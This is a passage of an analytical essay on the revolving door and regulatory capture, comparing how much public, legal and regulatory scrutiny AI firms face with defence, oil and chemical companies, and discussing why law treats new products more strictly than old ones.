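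Newer counts focus on people with more power. The Quincy Institute found that 26 of the 32 four-star generals and admirals who had retired in the previous five years went into the arms business. Fifteen became directors of or advisers to small and medium-sized contractors, and five became executives at a top contractor, according to *Majority of Retired 4-Star Officers Got Jobs in Defense Industry* (2023). A report by Senator Elizabeth Warren counted at least 672 former officials, officers and members of Congress who worked as lobbyists, directors or executives for the 20 largest defence companies in 2022. *The revolving door for military lobbyists is stronger than ever* (Giorno, 2023) notes that Warren's staff drew partly on company disclosures and a database kept by the research group OpenSecrets.

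For thirty years the Pentagon ran a fellowship that placed serving officers in companies, including military contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing. Responsible Statecraft reported, when the programme was about to close, that former fellows were more than twice as likely as the average Pentagon official to work for a military contractor later. The fellowship may have changed their plans, or it may have attracted officers who already wanted a business career.

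Under a 2017 law, the Pentagon's most senior officials may not lobby any part of the department, or do background work for other people's lobbying, for two years after they leave. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more* describes a 2026 Pentagon proposal to limit the two-year ban to an official's own former office and allow background work. The department argues that the present rules are hard to enforce, deter recruits and cut it off from its former staff's expertise. Critics reply that people usually evade a cooling-off period by consulting behind the scenes. A similar proposal failed in 2020.

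### The chemicals office at EPA

Staff can also move from industry into government. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has put four people with industry backgrounds in charge of the Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Chemical Safety and Pollution Prevention, which reviews new chemicals and regulates pesticides.

| Official | Post | Earlier employers |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas Troutman | Assistant administrator (head of the office) | American Cleaning Institute |
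| Nancy Beck | Principal deputy | American Chemistry Council, then the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth |
| Lynn Dekleva | Deputy for new chemicals | DuPont, American Chemistry Council |
| Kyle Kunkler | Deputy for pesticides | American Soybean Association |

The American Cleaning Institute, a trade association, has members including the chemical makers BASF and Dow, according to Sludge's *Lobbyist-Led EPA Office Set to Add a New Chemical Industry Hire* (2025). The soybean association represents farmers, who use pesticides rather than make them. Beck and Dekleva had worked in the same office during the first Trump administration. Chemical Processing's *Two Former American Chemistry Council Employees Appointed to EPA* cites press reports that Beck played a key role during that time in scaling back proposed bans on asbestos and methylene chloride, a solvent.

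In October 2025 the American Chemistry Council declared its "strong support" for Troutman, and the Senate confirmed him that December. Two months later he gave the keynote at the council's conference. Kelleher (2026) reported in *EPA Official Touts Controversial TSCA Reforms* that Troutman blamed the Biden administration for a growing backlog of new chemicals awaiting review and promised reforms to clear it.

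In December 2025 EPA also published a draft that would raise the level of formaldehyde it treats as safe to breathe. The chemistry council had long opposed the agency's stricter assessment. In a March 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Merkley (2026), senators asked why EPA had replaced restrictions on dicamba, a weedkiller that can drift onto neighbouring fields. The soybean association wanted to keep dicamba available. The senators also requested the four officials' calendars. Later that month the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) wrote to all four about recusal, the practice of staying out of decisions that involve a former employer.

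The appointments, the earlier jobs, the speech and the policy changes are all on the public record, but the claim that the earlier jobs caused the changes is an inference. Friends of the Earth Action, a campaign group, draws that inference confidently in *The Chemical Industry Has Infiltrated Trump's EPA*, and adds that EPA had to weaken its ethics standards to let the appointees in. But a president who wants lighter regulation will choose officials who agree, and such people often have industry careers. Under such a president, officials recruited from universities might have made much the same decisions. Water Education Foundation's *Trump puts industry insiders in charge of overseeing chemical safety* describes the appointments as part of a wider Republican push for faster approvals.

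Close ties between firms and an agency do not by themselves show that the public loses. Congress gave EPA 90 days to review a new chemical, so an official who speeds up the reviews may be obeying the law. The public is worse off if reviewers then miss dangers they would otherwise have caught. Toxicologists disagree about whether there is a dose below which formaldehyde does not cause cancer, and the right limit depends partly on the answer.

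A better test would compare chemicals in which the officials' former employers had a stake with similar chemicals in which they had none. If the office was lenient with both, the president's general policy would be the more likely explanation. If it was lenient only with the former employers' products, that would suggest the connections mattered. The calendars could show whom the officials met before each decision, though a meeting alone would be weak evidence.

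### What a connection is worth

Economists have measured the value of connections more directly in two other settings. One is lobbying, where former congressional staff are in demand. Critics say that clients pay for these lobbyists' contacts, while lobbyists tend to say that clients pay for their knowledge of policy and procedure. High earnings are consistent with both explanations because an able person with good connections would earn well either way.

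Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated the value of lobbyists' connections from the value of their policy knowledge by studying lobbyists who had worked for a senator. When the senator left office, these lobbyists kept their knowledge, but that connection lost its value. Their revenue fell by 24% on average. In an earlier summary of the research, *The Power of K Street*, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss for a typical lobbyist at $177,000 a year and found that it lasted at least three years.

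Former staffers' revenue dropped abruptly when their senator left, rather than continuing an earlier decline. It also fell when the departure was unexpected, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010). This makes it less likely that the losses arose because weak staff gravitate to weak senators and both were already in decline. The loss was larger when the politician was more senior.

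So clients do pay for access, but lobbyists keep about three-quarters of their revenue after losing that access, and some of that must reflect expertise. It is less clear what clients get for their money, because the research measures lobbyists' earnings and not whether any law changed. Clients may overpay for a meeting that achieves nothing.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) were able to observe official decisions by studying examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors and pay much more. The law firm's and examiner's names both appear on the cover sheet of the office's letters, so each side knows whom it is dealing with.

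A study of more than a million patent applications compared how the same examiner treated different firms. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who would normally approve 60 out of 100 applications would approve about 68 to 71 from a future employer. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical field, so examiners could not have produced this result by picking easy applications.

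An examiner might favour a firm out of genuine respect for its work and later join it for the same reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several further tests to see whether the hope of a job was a better explanation:

- Examiners who later left for a law firm also granted 6.2 to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postal district as that employer. People often look for work in a particular place, and these firms might have hired them too.
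- The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring.
- Departing examiners were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.
- Patents granted to a future employer received 21 to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were less important.

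Tabakovic and Wollmann's study is some of the best evidence that the revolving door changes decisions. They stress that an unspoken understanding, or just a social norm, would produce the same pattern in the data as a corrupt bargain.

### When a future job makes officials stricter

The prospect of a private job can also make officials tougher on the firms they regulate. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research by deHaan and colleagues (2015) on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. Law firms that defend companies against the commission tended to hire its tougher lawyers, plausibly because clients in trouble want someone who can build a strong case, and government lawyers best show that skill by building strong cases for the commission. Earlier research on bank examiners generally found no evidence of capture either.

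These findings are compatible with the patent results, because a lawyer could be tough in general and still go easy on one company whose defence lawyers might offer a job. The research on the commission's lawyers could not have detected this, since it did not track how they treated particular defendants. Defence purchasing is probably closer to the patent office, because an acquisition officer deals repeatedly with a few companies that are also the obvious future employers, but nobody has yet run an equally careful test on weapons contracts.

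Better job prospects after leaving government may also attract more capable people to public service and make them work harder while they are there. For this reason, Tabakovic and Wollmann do not think their results alone justify longer cooling-off periods. Banning patent examiners from later working for law firms might make them more impartial, but it might also leave the patent office with fewer good examiners.

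### Why firms that lobby keep lobbying

Personal connections fade when people leave office, but the set of companies that lobby changes very little. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) followed 3,260 listed American companies from 1998 to 2006. Only 10% ever lobbied the federal government in that period. A company that lobbied in one year had a 92% chance of lobbying the next, and in a typical year 96% of lobbying spending came from companies that had also lobbied the year before.

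They explain this by the cost of starting. A new entrant has to find lobbyists, teach them about its business, learn the disclosure rules and work out which legislators might help. It also gets better with practice, as officials come to trust it. A firm's choice each year then looks roughly like this:

gain from lobbying now = expected benefit − running cost − set-up cost (if it did not lobby last year) + value of being ready next year

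Suppose a bill is worth $300,000 to each of two companies, and a lobbying office costs $250,000 to set up and $200,000 a year to run. The company that already has an office would gain $100,000, while the other would lose $150,000 in the first year and need two more years of equally valuable bills to make a profit. In a year when the benefit is only $150,000, the first company may keep its office open at a $50,000 loss to avoid paying the set-up cost again later.

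Large firms might also lobby every year because they always have something at stake. A change in immigration law helped to distinguish between the explanations. The annual limit on H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers, fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004 when a temporary law expired. Among companies likely to care, the share lobbying on immigration doubled from 6% to 12% in a year, according to the researchers' summary on VoxEU, a website where economists present their work. Almost all the additional companies already lobbied on other issues. Firms that had never lobbied did not start, even if they relied heavily on the visas.

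This gives incumbents an advantage without any misconduct. When a new issue arises, they can redirect the lobbyists they already employ, while a newcomer that the same rule would hurt as badly may stay silent. Legislators then hear mostly from companies they have heard from before. Kerr and colleagues suggest that this is one reason economic policy changes slowly, which makes investment easier to plan but also keeps bad rules in place.

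Small firms can share the set-up cost of lobbying by joining a trade association. A rich newcomer can pay the full cost itself and hire a senator's former aide to make introductions, though the aide's connections may be less useful once the senator leaves office.

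## Whether newcomers do attract more scrutiny

Whether AI firms receive more scrutiny than defence contractors, energy companies and chemical makers depends on the kind of scrutiny. Defenders of the AI firms usually assume that they do, and this is probably the easiest of their premises to test, because it can be checked against polls, statutes, fines and court filings. Americans now think about as badly of AI as of the oil industry, and on some questions worse. But the older industries operate under many more binding rules, and no company founded to develop AI has paid penalties on the scale of theirs.

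### Six kinds of scrutiny and how to count them

| Kind | What researchers can count | Who receives more |
|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | Critical articles, or the critical share of all articles | No good comparison exists |
| Public opinion | People with a negative view | AI and oil are close, with AI worse on some questions |
| Legislative inquiry | Hearings, subpoenas and letters to firms | No good comparison exists |
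| Binding rules | Legal duties, and approvals a firm needs before it sells | Incumbents |
| Penalties | Fines and their total value | Incumbents, unless older technology giants count as AI firms |
| Lawsuits | Cases, sums paid and what plaintiffs demand | Incumbents by sums paid, though AI firms face an unusually sweeping demand |

A raw count can mislead because industries differ in size and in how much damage they do. Suppose researchers count critical newspaper articles about an old industry and a new one. The figures in this example are invented.

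| | Old industry | New industry | Who receives more |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Critical articles this year | 6,000 | 1,500 | Old, by 4 to 1 |
| Revenue | $1,200 billion | $100 billion | |
| Articles per $1 billion of revenue | 5 | 15 | New, by 3 to 1 |
| Deaths caused this year | 6,000 | 3,000 | |
| Articles per death | 1 | 0.5 | Old, by 2 to 1 |
| Critical articles five years ago | 6,000 | 300 | |
| Growth in five years | None | Fivefold | New |

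An executive in the new industry has watched criticism grow fivefold and may sincerely feel singled out, but a campaigner against the industry can use the same articles to reply that newspapers print half as much about each death it causes.

Harm is the hardest of these quantities to measure for AI, since much of the worry is about disasters that haven't happened. If the new industry also had a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that kills a million people, that would add an expected 10,000 deaths a year to the 3,000, and coverage would drop from 0.5 articles per expected death to about 0.12. Someone who thinks the chance is zero would still get 0.5. Two people can therefore count the same articles, fines and hearings and still disagree about whether AI gets too much attention, because they disagree about how dangerous it is.

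### Public opinion

In Gallup's ratings, Americans view the computer industry much more favorably than oil and gas, an older industry. *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings* reports that 59% of Americans viewed the computer industry positively in August 2025, second only to farming among 25 sectors. Oil and gas was at 27% positive and 53% negative in Gallup's *Work and Education* (2024). Its positive rating rose eight points over the next year, to about 35%.

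But "computer industry" probably makes people think of laptops at least as much as of OpenAI, and AI wasn't among Gallup's 25 sectors. YouGov's *Industry Evaluations* (2024) shows how much the label matters. It surveyed about 1,100 Americans on whether each of 23 industries generally acts in Americans' best interests. 59% said technology does, but only 37% said the same of artificial intelligence, close to the 39% for oil and gas.

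A year later, YouGov's *Industry Jobs* (2025) asked whether the country would be better or worse off if more people worked in various industries. AI did clearly worse than oil this time.

| Poll | Question | AI | Technology or computers | Oil and gas |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| YouGov, December 2024 | Acts in Americans' best interests: agree / disagree | 37% / 49% | 59% / 32% | 39% / 54% |
| Gallup, August 2025 | Positive view | Not asked | 59% | About 35% |
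| YouGov, December 2025 | More workers would leave the country better / worse off | 27% / 31% | 57% / 6% | 37% / 18% |

The two YouGov polls used different questions, so comparing them doesn't show that opinion of AI fell relative to oil. People who expect AI to destroy jobs might dislike the idea of more people working on it without thinking that AI companies behave worse than oil companies.

None of these polls covered arms makers or chemical companies. In the December 2025 poll, 44% thought the military should have more workers and 14% thought it should not. Gallup (2026) found that 61% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, but that confidence may not extend to arms makers such as Lockheed Martin. A 14% favourable rating worried the chemical industry in 1990, but that figure is too old to be useful.

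Americans' views of AI itself have become more clearly negative. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask*, compared five recent surveys that ask about AI in different ways, and all five found more people negative than positive. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one when Pew first asked in 2021. The numbers still depend on the wording. Pew offered a middle option, which 37% chose. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 55% chose harm and 34% chose good.

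AI also rated poorly compared with political figures and agencies. Fortune (2026) reported in March that AI was less popular among registered voters than Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose negative ratings exceeded its positive ratings by 18 points.

Roser left out surveys based on opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's random sample. YouGov's 2024 industry comparison also used an opt-in panel, so its figures for young adults need particular care. It found that 58% of people under 30 agreed that the AI industry acts in Americans' interests, compared with 24% of those aged 65 and over. By October 2026 the pattern had reversed. A random-sample poll in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found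 that 65% of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those over 40. Young people may have changed their minds quickly, or the earlier figure may have been wrong.

Most people in Britain have a negative opinion of AI firms, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, though tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five aren't fans of the AI giants. In June, YouGov (2026) had recorded similar unfavourable ratings for utility companies (62%) and social media companies (57%), and a higher one for tobacco companies (77%). AI firms' poor standing in Britain therefore looks fairly ordinary for a large, disliked industry. If anything, Britons seem harder on the companies than on the technology.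 In official statistics from ONS (2026), 38% saw more risks than benefits in AI, 13% saw more benefits, and 43% thought the two were equal.

Some of this distrust has little to do with AI. Saad (2026) reported in *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* that Americans' average confidence in national institutions had been below 30% for five years in a row. In the same June survey, 20% had a lot of confidence in large technology companies and 17% in big business generally, so the survey does not show special hostility toward technology companies.

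Public opinion also doesn't follow conduct closely. Oil and gas had a 21% positive rating in August 2009 and 20% in August 2010, a few months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Its rating was lower in 2008, at 15%, when petrol was very expensive but no comparable accident had happened. In 2020, when the pandemic had made petrol cheap, it reached 43%. Respondents were apparently judging the industry by petrol prices. Technology's ratings have also changed considerably. The internet industry fell from 60% positive in 2015 to 36% in 2024, and the computer industry fell from 75% in 2017 to 52%, before recovering to 59%.

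Public trust in how businesses use AI has not risen with familiarity so far. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 70% of Americans considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% two years earlier, yet fewer trusted businesses to use it responsibly.

Local opposition is strong, at least to AI data centres. Seven in ten Americans oppose building one in their area, and 48% strongly oppose it, according to *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). To show a double standard, though, a pollster would have to ask the same people about a refinery or a chemical plant on the same site.

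The polls partly support the defenders' premise. AI is unpopular and has quickly become more so. But the evidence that people think worse of AI firms than of oil companies comes from one question about jobs, and nobody has usefully compared AI firms with weapons makers or chemical companies.

### Press coverage and legislative inquiry

Researchers measure press coverage by content analysis. They collect articles from a database, write rules for what counts as critical, and have two or more people code a sample to check that they agree. Counting every article that names a company doesn't measure scrutiny, because a search for "OpenAI" also returns product reviews and fundraising news, and a search for "Lockheed Martin" also returns articles about share prices and air shows.

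*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), a study of British news about AI by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, found that nearly 60% of the articles concerned industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. But the study predates ChatGPT, and coverage has probably become more critical since. It also covered only AI. Supporting the claim that the press is harder on AI firms would require a count that applies one definition of "critical" to AI firms and to arms, oil and chemical companies over the same years. Without such a count, the claim is an impression, although there are reasons to expect journalists to favour stories about new companies.

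Hearings are easier to count but harder to interpret, because a simple tally gives an adversarial hearing the same weight as a friendly one. In October 2021 a House committee questioned the heads of four oil companies about whether the industry had misled the public on climate change, and its chair then subpoenaed their documents. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared before a Senate subcommittee, proposed a licensing system for powerful models and had a largely friendly reception.

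Legislators can also pay less attention to an industry even when its conduct hasn't changed. Carrigan found that Congress rarely questioned the offshore drilling regulator about its rules in the years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. If legislators questioned AI executives more often than oil executives in some recent year, that might reflect leniency towards oil as much as severity towards AI.

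### Binding rules

RegData, a project of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, is the best-known attempt to count American rules by industry. Its software searches federal regulations for words that create duties or prohibitions, such as "shall", "must" and "may not", and estimates which industries each passage concerns. This gives a rough idea of volume, but it counts a requirement to keep a form on file the same as a ban on opening a factory without a licence. A regulation that adopts an American Petroleum Institute standard by citing it might add only one or two to the total, even though the standard contains hundreds of requirements. The industrial classification RegData uses also has no separate category for AI developers.

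Critics of AI companies often say that the law regulates sandwiches more than AI. They have a point about permission. A typical American sandwich shop needs a permit from the local health department before it opens, must keep cold fillings at 41°F (5°C) or below, and can lose the permit after a bad inspection.

However, AI developers do have their own rules. The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must document their models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

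California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of any such developer's revenue. AI companies are also subject to the same copyright, privacy, fraud and consumer protection laws as everyone else.

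Neither the European nor the Californian law requires developers to get official approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Since August 2023, however, China has required many public chatbot services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government.

The sandwich comparison is therefore wrong if it means that AI is unregulated, but an American company can, roughly speaking, release a powerful model without asking anyone. Self-regulation hasn't filled that gap. ABC News reported that President Trump met technology leaders at the White House in September 2026 and announced that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Chemical companies made a similar promise with Responsible Care, which brought no detectable additional cut in toxic emissions.

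Energy and chemical companies face much heavier rules than the sandwich shop or the AI developer. Nuclear plants and most new chemicals, for example, need official approval in advance. Defence is less clear, because the Pentagon imposes many of its rules through contracts. An AI firm that sells to the Pentagon takes on many of the same terms, so part of the difference comes from the customer rather than from age.

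AI firms have a stronger complaint if people measure the change in regulation rather than the total. Very few laws anywhere dealt specifically with general-purpose models before 2023, and the companies now have to comply with several at once. A new firm may feel three new laws more keenly than an oil company feels 300 old ones, even though the oil company has more to obey.

### Penalties

Violation Tracker, a database run by the research group Good Jobs First, collects the penalties that American agencies and courts impose on companies. The penalty totals do not favour any particular company, but they depend on how much harm a company did, whether anyone caught it and whether a rule prohibited what it did.

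Established firms have agreed to some very large settlements. In 2015 BP agreed to pay $20.8 billion to settle federal and state claims over the Deepwater Horizon spill, including a $5.5 billion civil penalty under the Clean Water Act. In 2024 RTX, the second-largest Pentagon contractor, agreed to pay more than $950 million over inflated prices, foreign bribery and export violations. Chemical makers have sometimes received lighter penalties, as DuPont did after it withheld what it knew about C8.

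Companies founded to develop AI have paid much less to regulators. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and the company challenged the fine in court.

The comparison changes if older technology companies count as AI firms. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook, now Meta, $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order. That is nearly as much as BP's civil penalty for one of the worst oil spills in history, which makes it a very heavy punishment relative to physical damage. But the fine had nothing to do with frontier AI, and anyone who cites it as evidence of hostility to AI companies has to accept that Meta was already an established company with a long regulatory record.

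Low penalties could mean either that AI firms have behaved well or that officials have had few specific rules to enforce. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August, so past totals are a poor guide to future penalties.

### Lawsuits

A lawsuit needs only a plaintiff and a filing fee, so the number of cases is weak evidence of whether a company did anything wrong. The sums that companies pay are more informative. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated books to build its models. In 2023 3M agreed to pay American water utilities more than $10 billion, spread over many years, because of PFAS in drinking water. The older company agreed to pay more, though Anthropic was only four years old when it settled.

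On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders, who have warned that the technology could threaten humanity.

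Oil companies have faced more suits over a longer period. Since 2017 dozens of American states, cities and counties have sued them over climate change, mostly seeking money to cover damage or alleging that the companies misled the public. California's 2023 case against five oil companies and the American Petroleum Institute also uses the state's law on unfair business practices. California accuses the companies of hiding from the public what they knew. The plaintiffs in the AI suit make nearly the opposite complaint, that the companies announced the danger and continued anyway.

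Few of the climate cases ask a court to stop the companies from producing oil. Environmental groups do sue to block individual pipelines and lease sales, sometimes successfully. *Juliana v. United States* is perhaps the nearest equivalent to the AI suit. In that case, 21 young people asked for a national plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions, but they sued the government instead of the oil companies. The courts dismissed the case without a trial after almost ten years.

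The AI plaintiffs are therefore asking for something that climate plaintiffs have rarely sought directly from companies. They may also want more than the public does. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September CBS News poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. The plaintiffs' demand is good evidence that some campaigners regard frontier AI as uniquely dangerous. It would be evidence that the law treats AI companies more harshly only if a judge granted an order against them on grounds that courts have rejected in cases against older industries.

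## Why law is often stricter on new products than on old ones

Energy and chemical companies face far more binding rules than AI developers. Within those industries, though, the strictest rules often apply to whatever is newest. An American company can't start making a new chemical until EPA has ruled on it, while thousands of older chemicals that EPA has never fully evaluated remain on sale. Some of the reasons for this difference are defensible, and it can arise without capture.

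### Screening and standard setting

Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, described two ways of regulating a hazard. Under screening, a company must show that a product is acceptably safe and get permission before selling it. Under standard setting, companies carry on as they are until an agency can show that a product or practice is dangerous and tells them how to change it. Huber found that Congress usually screened new risks and set standards for old ones. For example, a nuclear power station needed a licence, while coal plants mostly had to meet standards.

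The difference matters most when the evidence is poor, because the same gap in the evidence can keep a new product off the market while an old one stays on sale. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes cancer, because the government had not shown that the limit would reduce a significant risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse a new food additive without showing any risk if the manufacturer has not proved it safe.

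Screening also moves costs to the company. If the tests for a new pesticide cost $20 million and the maker expects to earn $19 million from it, the maker will never apply, however safe the pesticide is. Delay hurts an applicant whose patent is running out, but it lets a company that is waiting for a standard put off the cost of complying.

Laws that tell agencies to set standards also usually restrict how much an agency can make an industry spend. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a limit on cotton dust even though the government estimated that 15% of textile workers would still get a lung disease under it. The law required the limit to be feasible, and a stricter one would have cost the industry too much.

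Huber, writing in a journal of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, argued that too much screening makes life more dangerous. He overstated the safety of new technologies when he called them "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replaced. Chlorofluorocarbons replaced toxic and flammable refrigerants in the 1930s and seemed harmless until the 1970s, when chemists found that they destroy the ozone layer. Marchant, in *Lessons for New Technologies*, similarly claims that regulators discriminate against fields such as biotechnology and nanotechnology even though these are at least as safe as existing technologies. But nanotechnology covers products as different as sunscreen and computer chips, so it is hard to see how anyone could show that the whole field is that safe.

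### Chemicals, power plants and cigarettes

After Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, EPA listed about 62,000 chemicals already in commerce, which companies could keep making without a review. The list included C8, a PFAS chemical that DuPont had used for decades. To restrict a listed chemical, EPA had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1991 a federal appeals court relied on those requirements to overturn most of an asbestos ban that EPA had spent ten years preparing.

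Huber was right that the act screened new chemicals, but the screening was loose. Makers had to notify EPA 90 days before starting production. They did not have to run safety tests first, and they could go ahead if the agency did nothing.

The present rules date from 2016, when Congress amended the act. EPA now has to evaluate old chemicals and no longer has to choose the least burdensome way to regulate them. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still in use in the United States. The amendment also tightened the screening of new chemicals, which can no longer enter the market simply because EPA has not acted. The law now treats old and new chemicals more alike, but it is still stricter on new ones. It requires EPA to have at least 20 evaluations of high-priority old chemicals under way, out of roughly 40,000 chemicals in active use.

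The Clean Air Act of 1970 made a similar division. EPA set national emission limits for new and substantially modified plants, while Congress left most limits on existing plants to the states. Exempting existing products or plants from a rule that new ones must meet is called grandfathering. Many legislators expected the old plants to close within a few decades, but owners could repair them without losing the exemption, and some coal plants from the 1950s were still running after 2000. A 1990 reform capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from old and new power plants but kept the stricter limits for new ones.

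The contrast is sharpest for tobacco. Smoking kills more than 480,000 Americans a year, according to figures in Wansley's *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016). Yet under a 2009 law, a cigarette that was on sale by 15 February 2007 can stay on sale without review. A newer tobacco product needs an FDA order before it can be sold, though a cigarette maker can get an easier review by showing that its new brand is substantially equivalent to an old one. E-cigarettes, which heat a nicotine liquid instead of burning tobacco, had no equivalent older product, so their makers could not use the easier review.

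The FDA extended the law to e-cigarettes in 2016 and has since turned down applications for millions of products. It first authorised an e-cigarette in October 2021, a device made by the cigarette company R.J. Reynolds. It did not formally propose a limit on nicotine in ordinary cigarettes until January 2025.

### How a rule for new plants can keep an old one running

Suppose an old plant costs $40 per unit of output and emits 10 kg of pollution per unit. A new plant would cost $35 per unit, including construction, and emit 4 kg. The government then limits new plants, but not old ones, to 1 kg per unit, which raises the cost of a new plant to $45 per unit.

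| Owner's choice | Cost per unit | Emissions per unit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep the old plant | $40 | 10 kg |
| Build a new plant, without the rule | $35 | 4 kg |
| Build a new plant, under the rule | $45 | 1 kg |

Without the rule, the owner would build the new plant and emissions would fall to 4 kg. Under the rule, the old plant is cheaper, so the owner keeps it and emissions stay at 10 kg. *Redistributing Risk* (*Regulation*, 1985) argues more generally that a new power plant displaces the power, and the risk, that older plants produce. A rule that delays the new plant therefore prolongs the old plant's pollution.

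The harm may be temporary. Say repairs make the old plant $1 more expensive each year, so that after five years the owner switches to the $45 plant. By then the rule has caused 30 kg of extra pollution for each unit of yearly output (6 kg a year for five years). From then on it reduces pollution by 3 kg a year, because the owner has a 1 kg plant instead of a 4 kg one. Offsetting the extra 30 kg takes another ten years, so the rule reduces total pollution only after year 15.

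A charge on everyone's emissions avoids the problem. At $1 per kilogram, the old plant costs $50, the 4 kg plant $39 and the 1 kg plant $46, so the owner immediately replaces the old plant with the 4 kg one. At $4 per kilogram, the costs are $80, $51 and $49, so the owner builds the cleanest plant. The 1990 cap on sulphur dioxide worked roughly like this, because owners of old plants needed an allowance for every ton they emitted and could sell any they didn't use.

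### Why legislators exempt what already exists

The least charitable explanation is pressure from incumbents, who gain if a rule burdens only their future rivals, as Stigler's theory predicts. The 2009 tobacco law gives this explanation some support. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, backed the bill, and smaller rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after the company's main brand. But leading public health groups also backed it, and the FDA had no power over cigarettes before it passed. The company's intent and actions are documented, but it is much harder to show that they shifted the law away from the public interest.

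Regional politics may also have played a part. Huber found some merit in the economist Robert Crandall's suggestion that politically powerful northern states with old factories wanted strict rules for new ones, which companies were building mostly in the South.

A more respectable reason is fairness to people who have already invested. An owner who built a plant that met every rule of its day can reasonably complain if the government makes it worthless a year later. This argument weakens as the plant ages, and little of it remains once the owner has recovered the investment. It therefore supports an exemption with an end date, which the Clean Air Act's exemption lacked.

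Building safety in from the start is also often cheaper. In the example, cleaner equipment adds $10 per unit to the cost of a new plant. Fitting it to the old one might add $25, because engineers would have to shut the plant down and find room for equipment it wasn't designed to hold. The same money therefore prevents more pollution at new plants. This is a good reason to set different limits for new and old buildings and heavy machinery. It does not justify exempting old chemicals from testing, since a toxicity test costs about the same whatever the chemical's age.

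Huber thought the main cause was that legislators notice some losses and overlook others. The makers and users of a familiar product will complain if Congress bans it, but when screening keeps a better product off the market, the people who would have bought it don't know what they have lost. This explanation is plausible, and it does not depend on anyone having captured Congress.

### Carpenter's careful regulator

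Once a screen exists, older and larger firms often get through it faster than small new ones. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed that this would happen even if the regulator had no favourites, although many economists took it as a sign of capture.

In his model, a regulator reviews a drug without knowing how dangerous it is. The drug's true danger is μ, and the harm that the regulator has observed in trials by time *t* is

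X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where z(t) is random variation and σ measures how much of it there is. The regulator's estimate of μ improves as the trials go on. If the estimate has a variance of *v* at the start, then after time *t* its variance is

S(t) = 1 ÷ (1/v + t/σ²)

Patients want the drug, so the regulator has a reason not to delay. But if it approves a dangerous drug too early, it will damage its reputation for protecting the public, and a recall would not restore that reputation. The regulator therefore approves the drug once its estimated danger is low enough, and it requires a lower estimate while it is still very uncertain.

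Some of the danger depends on the drug and some on how careful the manufacturer is, which the regulator learns from the manufacturer's earlier applications. Suppose uncertainty about the drug contributes 1 to the variance and uncertainty about an unknown firm contributes another 1, so that *v* is 2. For a firm with a long record, the second part has shrunk to 0.1, and *v* is 1.1. Let σ² be 10, with time in months, and suppose for simplicity that the regulator waits until the variance has fallen to 0.5. This takes

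t = 10 × (1/0.5 − 1/v)

or 15 months for the unknown firm and about 11 for the familiar one, even if their drugs are equally safe. Carpenter found that a familiar firm can come out ahead even when its safety record is somewhat worse than average, because the regulator at least knows how careless it is.

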